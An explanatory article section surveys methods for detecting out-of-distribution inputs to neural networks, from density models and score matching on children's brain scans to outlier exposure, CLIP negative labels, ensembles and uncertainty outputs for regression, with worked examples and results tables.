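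The benefits may not carry over to other networks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) added ReAct and ASH to nine scores on many small image classifiers. ASH made little difference on average, and ReAct made the average result worse for all nine scores, although it helped in some cases. Sun, Guo and Li had found ReAct most effective at the last hidden layer, but this test applied it earlier in the network, so it is not an exact replication.

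### Why different images can have nearly the same features

All these feature-based methods fail if the network turns a strange image into the same features as a valid one. This can happen easily, because a network discards most of the information in an image. The bone-age network described earlier reduces 89,401 pixels to 2,048 features. If one feature were the sum of two pixels, the values 3 and 5 would give the same result as 8 and 0. A ReLU also outputs zero for every negative input, so the differences between those inputs are lost.

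Training encourages this. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs can ignore the background and the lighting. A network trained only on hand X-rays gains nothing from a feature that indicates whether the image shows a hand, because all its training images do. Training therefore does not reward a network for keeping the information that a detector would most need.

Researchers have constructed such images by starting from an unrelated image and adjusting its pixels until a late layer's activations match those of a chosen photograph. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that images matched to only one network are unrecognisable to people. Matching several networks at once could produce recognisable images, which suggests that different networks are insensitive to somewhat different changes in an image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*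 (2025) found that other networks were also much worse at recognising images matched at a late layer. These images come from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often an accidental fault would have the same effect.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) calls this problem feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives it as one reason distances in an ordinary network's feature space may not reflect the network's lack of relevant training data.

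One remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, their features h(x₁) and h(x₂) must satisfy

L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂),

where d is the distance between the inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. If L₁ is 0.1, two images that are 50 units apart must have features at least 5 units apart. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the lower limit prevents collapse. Enforcing it means training the network differently, so it isn't an option for a finished predictor.

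Even without collapse, a detector may measure distance in the wrong way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that only a few features help to separate valid inputs from a given kind of OOD input, and that nobody can identify these features from valid data alone. This may explain why Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales features by their variation, worked better than ordinary distance, while *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that such rescaling can make detection worse. Rescaling helps if OOD inputs, such as house numbers, differ from valid photographs in features that normally vary little, but it hides differences in features that already vary a lot.

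### Autoencoders and density models

A separate model of the input doesn't rely on the information the predictor kept. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. Its encoder E and decoder D learn from valid images only, and the score is the reconstruction error ‖x − D(E(x))‖². This assumes the autoencoder will rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Hendrycks and Gimpel similarly added a part that reconstructed the classifier's input, and this worked better than using the classifier's confidence alone on some tasks.

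An autoencoder can also rebuild some OOD images too well. Suppose its code stores the average brightness of each block of four pixels, and the decoder fills each block with that average. Noise then has a large reconstruction error because neighbouring pixels differ. A uniform grey image contains no brain but has no reconstruction error, so it would look more normal than any real scan.

Density models have a similar weakness. They learn a function p(x) that should be high for images like the training data, so rejecting images with a low p(x) seems sensible. A type called a normalising flow calculates p(x) exactly. It uses an invertible network f to turn an image into a list of numbers z = f(x) that should follow a simple distribution, usually a bell curve:

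log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the density it gave to other images in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density. The average was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, and the density of a typical house number was roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. A detector that rejects images with low density would therefore reject the valid photographs before the house numbers.

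They found the same problem with clothing and handwritten digits, with faces and house numbers, and with two other types of density model. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to photographs than to house numbers. Images of a single colour received the highest densities, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 flow. Averaging five independently trained flows did not help, and stopping the training earlier would not have helped either.

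### Why foreign images can get a higher density

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the problem to the pixel values of house numbers, which have roughly the same averages as those of CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. They first suspected the stretching term in the formula, which was much higher for house numbers, but flows in which this term is the same for every image had the same problem.

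A model that describes its training data perfectly can still assign higher density to data from a less varied source. Suppose the model is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, which matches the training source exactly. The log density at a value x is −0.92 − x²/2, so values from a source with mean 0 and variance v have an average log density of −0.92 − v/2. This is −1.42 for the training source (v = 1) and −1.17 for a source with half the variance. For images with 3,072 independent values each, the difference of 0.25 per value adds up to 768, which is a factor of e⁷⁶⁸ in density.

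The densest point is the one where every value is zero, but a random draw from the model almost never comes near it because so little of the space lies close to that point. The squares of the 3,072 values add up to about 3,072 in nearly every draw, while at the densest point they add up to zero. A point can therefore have a very high density and still be unlike anything the model produces.

Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the flows with a constant stretching term, which predicts higher densities for house numbers whatever weights training produces. Consistent with this, reducing the contrast of either set of images raised their densities. A faulty hospital scanner that produces an almost uniform grey image would be a particularly bad case, since a density check could rate the image as safer than any real scan.

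One fix is to reject inputs with unusually high densities as well as those with unusually low ones, but this fails if the two sources have similar densities. Another is to add a background model, p₀, that learns general properties of images, such as smoothness, and to score each input by log p(x) − log p₀(x). Both models give a plain grey image a high density, so the subtraction removes much of its advantage.

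*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) quotes an AUROC of 93% for this ratio on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. For clothing and digits, the ratio's developers reported 99.4%. Density alone scored 8.9%, meaning that it ranked the digits as more normal than the clothing in 91% of pairs. The ratio needed tuning to reach 99.4%, and Mahmood and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the published code.

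Nalisnick and colleagues mention two other fixes. One is to train several density models and also consider how much their results for an image differ. The other is to show the model examples of outliers during training. They caution that the problem may be a fundamental limitation of densities for inputs with so many dimensions.

### Score matching on children's brain scans

Mahmood and colleagues use the slope of the density instead of its height. Here "score" means the gradient of log p(x), which lists the small pixel changes that would increase the density fastest. For the bell curve above, the score is −x, so it is zero at the centre and grows in magnitude farther out.

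A network can learn the score without calculating the density. The researchers add random noise of a known strength σ to a valid image x to get a noisy image x̃, then train the network to output (x − x̃)/σ². This output points from the noisy image back towards the original.

The detector needs more than one noise level because the density can also be flat far from valid images. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution that has a large peak of valid points at 10 and a tiny peak of outliers at 50. The slope is zero at the top of the tiny peak, so an outlier there looks valid. Adding noise smooths the distribution. With σ = 10, the large peak still has too little effect on the slope at 50, but with σ = 20 it makes the score there noticeably longer. That much noise also blurs the difference between valid points and nearby outliers, which are easier to detect with less noise.

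The detector therefore calculates the score's length at ten noise levels, from 0.01 to 1, and uses the ten lengths to describe the image. A simpler model learns which combinations of lengths are common among valid images and rejects images with other combinations. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, three versions of this detector had AUROCs of 95.5% to 99.1% on house numbers and 100% on both uniform and Gaussian noise. Their AUROCs on clothing and digits were only 69% to 83%.

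The medical test used about 10,000 slices from brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 for training. The OOD inputs came from children aged 1, 2, 4 and 6. The researchers compared their detector with f-AnoGAN, which tries to rebuild each scan with an image generator, and with a ResNet-50 classifier they had trained to distinguish scans of children aged 9 to 11 from those of one-year-olds.

| Age of OOD children | Score matching, AUROC | Score matching, FPR95 | Classifier, AUROC | Classifier, FPR95 | f-AnoGAN, AUROC | f-AnoGAN, FPR95 |
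|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 100% | 0% | 72.4% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 0.6% | 64.8% | 41.9% | 90.6% | 62.7% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 23.7% | 80.0% | 45.0% | 87.9% | 60.9% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 30.5% | 81.5% | 44.9% | 74.6% | 78.1% |

Score matching detected the children's scans less reliably the closer the children were in age to the training group. Even with an AUROC of 95%, the detector accepted almost a third of the six-year-olds' scans at the FPR95 threshold.

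All the younger children's scans came from a different study, so the detector may have responded partly to differences in scanners or procedures. Those differences probably don't explain the whole result, since results also varied with age among scans from the same study. The scans were also unfamiliar rather than meaningless. A follow-up, *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024), adapts the method to locate anomalies within an image.

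### Checking the type of image first

The ResNet-50 in this comparison is an example of a much simpler safeguard, a first model that checks whether an image is of the right type before it reaches the predictor. For a bone-age program, a designer could train a classifier on hand X-rays and a varied collection of other images, such as chest X-rays, photographs and noise. The program would estimate an age only if the classifier labelled the image a hand X-ray. This would probably have rejected most of the flowers and cars in Yi and colleagues' test, because such images are easy to collect for training.

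The weakness is that the first model is also a classifier and must choose between the types it knows. Training on one-year-olds gave perfect detection of other one-year-olds, but the AUROC on two-year-olds was only 64.8%.

Some of that drop probably comes from how Mahmood and colleagues scored the classifier. For one-year-olds, they used the output for the "reject" class. For the other ages, they used the larger of the two probabilities as the sign of a normal scan. A two-year-old's scan therefore counted as normal if the classifier confidently labelled it as a one-year-old's. A real image-type check would have rejected that scan, so the table may underestimate how well such a check would work on these ages.

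An image-type check can run alongside a more general detector, since the two may catch different faults. Together they also reject more valid images than either does alone, almost 10% if each independently rejects 5%.

### Detectors built on vision-language models

Many of the newest detectors use pretrained vision-language models, which can classify images using written descriptions. The best known of these models is CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network. The two networks were trained on images and their captions to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and a matching text. To classify a new image, CLIP compares its list with the list for a short description of each class and chooses the class with the closest match.

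*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that adds "negative" labels, which are names of things that are not valid classes. Let h(x, y) be the similarity between image x and the description of label y, multiplied by a constant. The score is the share of the softmax total that goes to valid labels:

S(x) = Σ_valid exp(h(x, y)) / (Σ_valid exp(h(x, y)) + Σ_negative exp(h(x, y))).

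Suppose the only valid label is "hand X-ray" and the negative labels are "flower" and "car". A hand X-ray whose scaled similarities to these three labels are 25, 20 and 18, in that order, gets a score of 0.99. A photograph of a flower with similarities of 15, 28 and 19 gets about 0.000002. The detector needs only the names of the valid and negative labels, not training images for them.

The negative labels can also lead the detector to reject an image that matches none of the labels. If an image is equally similar to one valid label and 1,000 negative ones, its score is 1/1,001, so the detector rejects it. Noise may not score this low, because CLIP may not find it equally similar to every label.

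Much recent work concerns how to choose negative labels, because a label that overlaps with a valid class would make the detector reject valid images. *Debiased Negative Mining* corrects for bias in this choice. *NegAS* (2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar objects within a larger picture, uses a language model to generate labels and discards any that are too close to the valid classes, such as "school bus" or "sofa".

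Words are also an imperfect substitute for images. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews ways to reduce the mismatch. AdaNeg makes the negative examples more realistic by using likely OOD images that arrive during use. This could help with a fault that nobody anticipated, but the detector may also learn from valid images it rejected by mistake. LoCoOp adjusts the descriptions of valid classes so that they don't match irrelevant parts of an image, such as the background.

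These detectors don't use the predictor's features, so they can catch images that the predictor can't distinguish from valid ones. Their success depends on what the vision-language model learned and on whether words can describe the fault. The descriptions "flower" and "hand X-ray" are easy to tell apart, but a slightly blurred brain scan and a clear one fit almost the same description, even though the blur alone can change the estimated age by several years.

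## Training classifiers to decline or to be less confident

A detector added to a trained classifier can use only what the classifier has already learned. A designer who can retrain the classifier can also change what it learns, for example by giving it an output for invalid images or by training it to be less confident on them.

### An extra class for invalid images

The obvious remedy is to add a class for "none of these". For example, a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gets a fourth logit, and its training set includes pictures of other things labelled "none". The loss function stays the same, so the only new requirement is a collection of invalid images.

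The network may not learn to reject other kinds of invalid image, because the loss covers only the invalid images in the training set. Suppose a designer trains a network on hand X-rays and uses only random noise for the extra class. Neighbouring pixels are similar in an X-ray and unrelated in noise, so the network can separate the two almost perfectly by measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ. A photograph of a car shows mostly smooth surfaces, so its neighbouring pixels are also similar, and the network may well accept it as a hand.

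Adding cars to the training examples would help a network handle cars, but Barbu and Mou object that any finite set of examples covers only a tiny part of the space of possible images. For example, Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to a digit classifier's training data as an extra class, and after 15 rounds new searches still found images that fooled it. However, a network does not need to be trained on every invalid image if it generalises well from those in its training data. How well it generalises depends on which examples the designer chooses and what the network learns to do with them.

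### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the original classes and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over them when it sees an outlier. For K classes, the training objective is to minimise

average of −ln p_y(x) over valid images + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k(x′) over outliers,

where y is the correct class of the valid image x, and λ sets how much the outliers matter (0.5 for images). Suppose an outlier gets logits of 6, 2 and 1 from the classifier for cats, dogs and horses, which means 97.6% confidence in "cat". Its outlier term is 3.02. If all three probabilities were a third, the term would be 1.10, the lowest possible value, so training pushes the logits closer together.

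The outliers for the small-image classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. The researchers removed every image that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets. They first trained each classifier normally, then trained it a little longer with the outliers. As few as 50,000 outliers worked almost as well as the full collection. For text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers.

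The table gives the AUROC of a detector that rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence is low, averaged over several OOD sources absent from the training data.

| Training data | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of photographs) | 64.9% | 92.2% |
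| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% |

For CIFAR-10, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of OOD images also rejected 34.9% of valid photographs before outlier exposure and 9.5% afterwards. The researchers chose λ to keep the effect on classification accuracy negligible.

Part of the gain on photographs of scenes and textures probably arose because a huge collection from the web contains pictures of almost everything, including some similar to the test images. This overlap doesn't explain all the results. The house-number classifier saw only ordinary photographs as outliers, yet its AUROC on small icons such as emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved from 79.9% to 99.8% on noise in which every value is one of two extremes.

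When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as the outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected other out-of-distribution images no better than before. Varied photographs work better as outliers, perhaps because no single cue separates them from the valid classes, so the network has to learn more about what valid images look like.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their quantity. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when it was trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with outliers from CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve, another detection measure, averaged 78.5% with 10 outlier classes and 85.1% with 30, but only 85.3% with 50. Outliers from an image generator trained to produce difficult examples raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC from 88.1% to only 89.6%, compared with 97.2%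 for outlier exposure with real photographs.

Giving more weight to outliers that were difficult for the classifier improved detection of the hardest OOD images but made detection of noise slightly worse. A hospital that collected only outliers that resemble its real inputs, such as wrist X-rays for a hand classifier, might therefore want to add some noise and photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried giving the classifier an extra class for outliers, but this worked less well than training it to spread its probability evenly over the existing classes. They do not explain why. One possibility is that an extra class needs features that respond to outliers, and an unfamiliar outlier may not activate them. A classifier trained to spread its probability evenly should still have low confidence in an image that activates no feature strongly.

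When the training set has unequal classes, they suggest training the classifier to give outliers probabilities that match each class's share of the data, instead of equal probabilities. This could be risky in medicine, where most training scans may be healthy, because the classifier would learn to call an invalid scan healthy with high confidence.

### Low confidence on noise

Noise is easier to obtain than a varied collection of photographs, since a computer can generate as much as the designer wants. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on valid images and noise in equal numbers. Their objective adds the following to the usual loss:

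λ · average of ln(max_k p_k(z)) over noise images z,

with λ = 1. For a classifier with ten classes, the logarithm is 0 when the classifier is fully confident and −2.30 when all ten probabilities are equal, so minimising the objective lowers the confidence on noise.

They made half the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from random values. They then blurred all the noise and restored its contrast, which produced soft blotches instead of static. A classifier therefore can't recognise this noise from large differences between neighbouring pixels.

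This method is called CEDA. A stronger version, ACET, first alters each noise image to make the classifier as confident as possible, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then trains the classifier to be less confident on the altered image. ACET takes more computation because the search for each altered image has 40 steps. The table shows average confidence for the CIFAR-10 classifier, with AUROC in brackets.

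| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% (82.7%) | 10.0% (100%) | 10.0% (100%) |
| Noise altered by a search | 100% (3.5%) | 98.5% (3.2%) | 11.2% (99.9%) |
| House numbers | 80.0% (85.0%) | 32.7% (97.8%) | 26.3% (98.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% (85.6%) | 76.1% (85.0%) | 76.4% (85.2%) |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% (87.2%) | 73.5% (86.4%) | 74.5% (85.8%) |

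Both methods lowered confidence on ordinary noise to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, and neither increased the classification error on CIFAR-10. Only ACET lowered confidence on noise altered by a search, which matters if someone might attack the system. Both methods also lowered confidence on house numbers but had almost no effect on other photographs. The effect was also uneven for the digit classifier, where ACET reduced average confidence from 65% to 24% on clothing but only from 82% to 75% on handwritten letters, which look much more like digits.

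A classifier trained on noise can learn to recognise noise and some simple images, but not unfamiliar photographs. A hospital program trained this way to read hand X-rays might detect the output of a broken sensor but fail to reject a chest X-ray.

ACET's effect on noise also has limits, because the network still uses ReLUs and the theorem about very distant inputs still applies. Hein and colleagues repeated their test in which they scaled noise and clipped it to the normal pixel range. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, ACET reduced the share of these images classified with over 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4%. For the house-number classifier, the share was still 50.2% with ACET.

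### A price on declining

Another approach, which needs no invalid images, adds an output for declining and lets the loss determine when the classifier should use it. *Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) bases such a loss on betting at a horse race. A gambler splits one unit of money among the horses and a reserve. Money on the winner is multiplied by a payoff o, money on the other horses is lost, and the reserve keeps its value.

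In the classifier, the classes are the horses, and a softmax over all the classes and the reserve decides the split. If the correct class y gets p_y and the reserve gets p_r, the loss is

−ln(o · p_y + p_r).

Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the money left after each race. The logarithm heavily penalises losing most of the money, so it favours keeping some back when the winner is uncertain.

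Suppose the payoff is 2 and a classifier must split its money among cat, dog, horse and the reserve. The table shows the best split when dog and horse are equally likely.

| Chance of cat | Best bet on cat | Best reserve | Average log of money, best split | Average log of money, no reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.02 | −0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.40 |

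If only one class is worth betting on, with probability p and payoff o, the best bet is a fraction (op − 1)/(o − 1) of the gambler's money. This fraction drops to zero when p falls to 1/o, so with a payoff of 2 the gambler should keep everything in reserve unless some class has a probability above 50%.

The payoff must lie between 1 and the number of classes. If it is below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the gambler should never bet. If it exceeds the number of classes, an equal bet on every horse guarantees a profit, so the gambler should never keep a reserve.

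The classifier still needs a rule for turning the split into a decision. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* gives one option, which is to answer if the payoff times the largest bet exceeds the reserve. In the table, the classifier would answer when the chance of cat is 0.9, since 2 × 0.8 is more than 0.2, and decline in the other two cases. Liu and colleagues instead have the classifier decline when the reserve exceeds a threshold. They can adjust this threshold after training to get any answer rate, the share of images on which the classifier gives a prediction.

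They compared their loss with two other methods. One applies a confidence threshold to an ordinary classifier. The other, SelectiveNet, trains a separate output to decide whether to answer and needs retraining for each answer rate. The table shows each method's error on the CIFAR-10 photographs it answered.

| Answer rate | Gamblers loss | Confidence threshold | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.12% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
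| 90% | 2.19% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 0.66% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

Part of the gamblers loss's advantage comes from producing a more accurate classifier, since its error was lower even when every method answered every input. When answering 90% of inputs, both the gamblers loss and SelectiveNet reduced the error to about 36% of its starting value. At 70%, SelectiveNet did better.

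On CIFAR-10, training with a payoff below 6.3 could produce a network that always declined. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data. The best payoff in the table was 2.2, but at that payoff the best reserve can be zero even when the answer is uncertain. If an image is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, betting half the money on each returns 1.1 times the stake whichever is correct, so there is no reason to hold any back, although any answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. Liu and colleagues note that one could calculate the best reserve directly from an ordinary classifier's probabilities, but argue that their loss helps mainly because the network learns better internal features.

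For OOD inputs, the main objection is that every training image has a correct class, so training never directly teaches the network to decline an invalid one. Liu and colleagues tested this with points on a plane, using two overlapping training clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and an OOD cluster at (5, −5) that appeared only in the test. Their network rejected the OOD points about as readily as points on the border between the training clusters. An ordinary network, scored by how spread out its probabilities were, rejected the OOD points only after it had rejected most of the valid ones.

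This test was rather easy, because (5, −5) is equally far from both training clusters. A network could reject it as ambiguous without detecting that it was unfamiliar. A cluster at (5, 5) would have been harder, because it lies far from the border, on one class's side.

There is still some reason to expect the loss to help, because Kang and colleagues found that outputs drift towards the best constant guess. With ten equally common classes and a payoff of 2.2, that guess is to keep everything in reserve, since each class has a probability of 10%, well below 1/2.2 (about 45%). But an image that strongly activates the features of some class would still get an answer.

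*Socrates Loss* (2026) also adds an "unknown" output, mainly to improve calibration. It penalises the classifier whenever a wrong class gets a higher probability than "unknown", and gives more weight to images that are hard to classify. It also adjusts the training targets using the classifier's earlier predictions. The classifier learns only from labelled images, so the objection about invalid inputs applies to this method too.

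### Disagreement among several predictions

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks with the same design, each trained with the usual loss from a different random starting point. On a clear picture of a cat, the networks should all answer "cat", and the average confidence stays high. On a strange image, three networks might answer "cat", "dog" and "horse", each with 97% confidence. If each splits the remaining 3% equally between the other two classes, the average is a third for every class.

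Barbu and Mou explain that training determines where the networks are confident near the training data, but that elsewhere their confidence depends largely on chance. Averaging leaves high confidence only where the networks' confident regions overlap. They add that averaging works well when the layer before the output has many features but fails when it has few.

The individual predictions also contain information that the average loses. If two networks both assign "cat" a probability of 50%, the image is probably ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty). If one assigns it 100% and the other 0%, the average is also 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer (epistemic uncertainty).

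An ensemble can be trained without invalid images, though it takes more computation. In Barbu and Mou's tests on CIFAR-10, using ten networks instead of one reduced the classification error from 5.99% to 4.59% and raised the average AUROC over three OOD datasets from 86.5% to 89.7%. With five networks, the AUROC was already 89.0%.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. It is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same image through the network many times. Each run switches off a different random set of units, so the predictions can differ. Large differences between them indicate uncertainty.

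*Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks Through Stochastic Inferences* (Seo, Seo and Han, 2019) found that the variation between stochastic runs of a network is closely related to the accuracy of its predictions. However, this variation was not a better guide than plain confidence in Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10. At a 90% answer rate, the error was 2.92% with Monte Carlo dropout and 2.89% with a simple confidence threshold.

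Both methods fail if the predictions agree on a wrong answer. If five networks chose among ten classes independently and at random, they would all agree on only one image in 10,000. Real networks are not independent, because they share the same design, training data and loss, which tends to make them learn similar features. If five digit classifiers all associate a long vertical stroke with the digit 1, they may all classify a picture of a pole as a 1. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a search found images that fooled the average of three networks. With Monte Carlo dropout, agreement is even more likely, since all the predictions come from the same trained weights.

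Networks can also agree because an image has little effect on any of them, so their outputs all move towards the single guess that would be best if they had to give the same one for every image. This is harmless when the classes are equally common, because that guess favours no class, but when some classes are more common than others, the shared guess can be confident.

Hein and colleagues cite an earlier medical study as evidence that ensembles and dropout can't be used for OOD detection. Barbu and Mou's results suggest that this claim is too strong for ensembles, which did help. But an AUROC of 89.7% still leaves many OOD images undetected.

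### Units that respond only near the training data

A more direct way to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs is to limit where the network's units respond. Barbu and Mou replace the last hidden layer's units with ones that output zero outside a limited region. Leaving out an optional constant, such a unit computes

f(x) = max(0, α(R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖²) + 2w·x),

where x is the list of incoming features, w the unit's weights, R a number that affects the size of the region, and α a number from 0 to 1. At α = 0, the formula becomes max(0, 2w·x), an ordinary ReLU unit. At α = 1, it becomes max(0, R − ‖x − w‖²), which is positive only when x is within √R of w.

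If the unit has a single input, with w = 2 and R = 1, it responds to every positive x at α = 0. At α = 0.8, it responds only between about 0.7 and 4.3, and at α = 1 only between 1 and 3. For any α above zero, the region where the unit responds is a sphere centred at w/α, and for these values of w and R it shrinks as α grows.

Each logit is a weighted sum of the units' responses, with no constant added. If an input lies outside every unit's region, all the responses are zero, so all the logits are zero and each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K.

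Training uses the usual classification loss and only valid images. Starting at α = 1 works badly, because units with small regions ignore most of the data, and small changes to their weights then have no effect on the loss. The researchers therefore train an ordinary network first, then increase α gradually as training continues. They stop at the largest α that still gives an acceptable error.

The table compares the version that retrains the whole network with three alternatives. SNGP is a network designed to keep distances between its features roughly in line with distances between its inputs. AUROC is averaged over three OOD datasets.

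| Method | AUROC, digits | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.9% | 86.5% | 5.99% | 76.6% | 26.18% |
| Compact support | 99.6% | 87.9% | 6.18% | 80.5% | 24.46% |
| SNGP | 98.7% | 89.1% | 6.35% | 76.8% | 26.30% |
| ACET | 97.0% | 89.7% | 8.44% | 79.5% | 32.24% |

The compact support network did best on digits and CIFAR-100, but SNGP and ACET did better on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of five ordinary networks almost matched the compact support network on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 80.4%, but took about four times as long to train.

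Barbu and Mou attribute ACET's high errors to a trade-off between accuracy and OOD detection, but their comparison doesn't establish this. They took the ACET figures from Hein and colleagues, whose ordinary networks had similar errors (8.87% on CIFAR-10 and 31.97% on CIFAR-100). Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how the two groups trained their networks.

The main objection to compact support is that its guarantee applies to the features entering the compact support layer, not to the image itself. The earlier layers consist of ordinary units, which can turn a strange image into features that lie inside a unit's region. Barbu and Mou acknowledge that this makes confident errors possible, but they argue that with 512 to 1,024 features, the regions fill a tiny fraction of the feature space, so an OOD image's features are unlikely to fall inside one. This argument would be more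 convincing if those features were scattered at random, but the earlier layers have learned to produce the features of valid images. They suggest using several compact support layers, which might limit the response in the image space more tightly.

### Pretraining on noise

Cheon and Paik, at the South Korean university KAIST, trace the overconfidence of untrained networks to the random weights that training normally starts from. To correct it, they added a short period of training on meaningless data before the real training.

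In this period of training, the network receives noise images with random class labels. Every value in the images is drawn from a bell curve. The images and labels are new at every step, so there is no pattern to learn. With ten equally likely labels, the network's accuracy stays at 10%, and it can reduce its loss only by becoming less confident.

If noise pretraining uses the usual loss, −ln(p), the average loss over the random labels is −(1/K) Σ ln p_k, the same as the outlier term in outlier exposure. Both methods therefore push the probabilities towards equality, but noise pretraining stops doing so before the network starts learning its real task, while outlier exposure continues during that learning.

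During pretraining, the network's confidence fell towards 10% on noise, and also on CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers, which it had not seen. The researchers then trained it on photographs in the usual way.

They measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Pretraining reduced this error for every network depth and training-set size they tried, most clearly for deep networks with little data. In six-layer networks trained on 4,000 photographs, average confidence and average accuracy no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. These networks were also more accurate than those without pretraining.

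When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on images of house numbers, pretraining significantly lowered their confidence and raised the AUROC for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. In a press release, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), KAIST says it expects the method to be useful at the start of training for nearly all deep learning models. It also suggests that overconfidence at that stage can contribute to false statements by generative AI.

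The experiments in the 2024 version are too limited to support such broad claims. The networks had two to six fully connected layers, with 256 units per hidden layer, and were trained on between 500 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Modern image classifiers are much larger and usually have convolutional or transformer layers. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used small networks and simple tasks, but expect the results to carry over because the method needs only a network that outputs probabilities. But later training could weaken the effect, since nothing in that training keeps confidence on noise low. The OOD test also used only one unfamiliar dataset and compared the pretrained networks with identical networks that had no pretraining, not with outlier exposure or an ensemble.

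## Uncertainty estimates for regression models

A classifier's confidence is an imperfect way to detect strange inputs, but a detector can at least compare it with a threshold. An ordinary regressor returns only its estimate, with no measure of confidence. If the regressor estimates a person's age from a scan, a program could reject ages outside the human range, but this would miss any strange scan that gets an ordinary age.

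Designers can add an uncertainty estimate to a regression model in several ways. Most of these methods were developed to describe errors on valid inputs, so the estimated uncertainty may not be larger when the input is noise.

### A predicted variance

The simplest change is to give the network a second output. The first is the estimated age μ, and the second is a standard deviation σ, which describes how far the real age y is likely to be from μ. The usual training loss assumes that the errors follow a bell curve:

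L = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term penalises a large σ, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with σ. If the estimate is wrong by 6 years, the loss is 6.11 for σ = 2, 3.21 for σ = 6 and 3.86 for σ = 18. The best σ for a single example equals the size of the error. The network can't compute that error in advance, so it learns the typical error for scans that look alike. If two people aged 58 and 66 have brains that look the same, the lowest average loss comes from an estimate of 62 with a standard deviation of 4.

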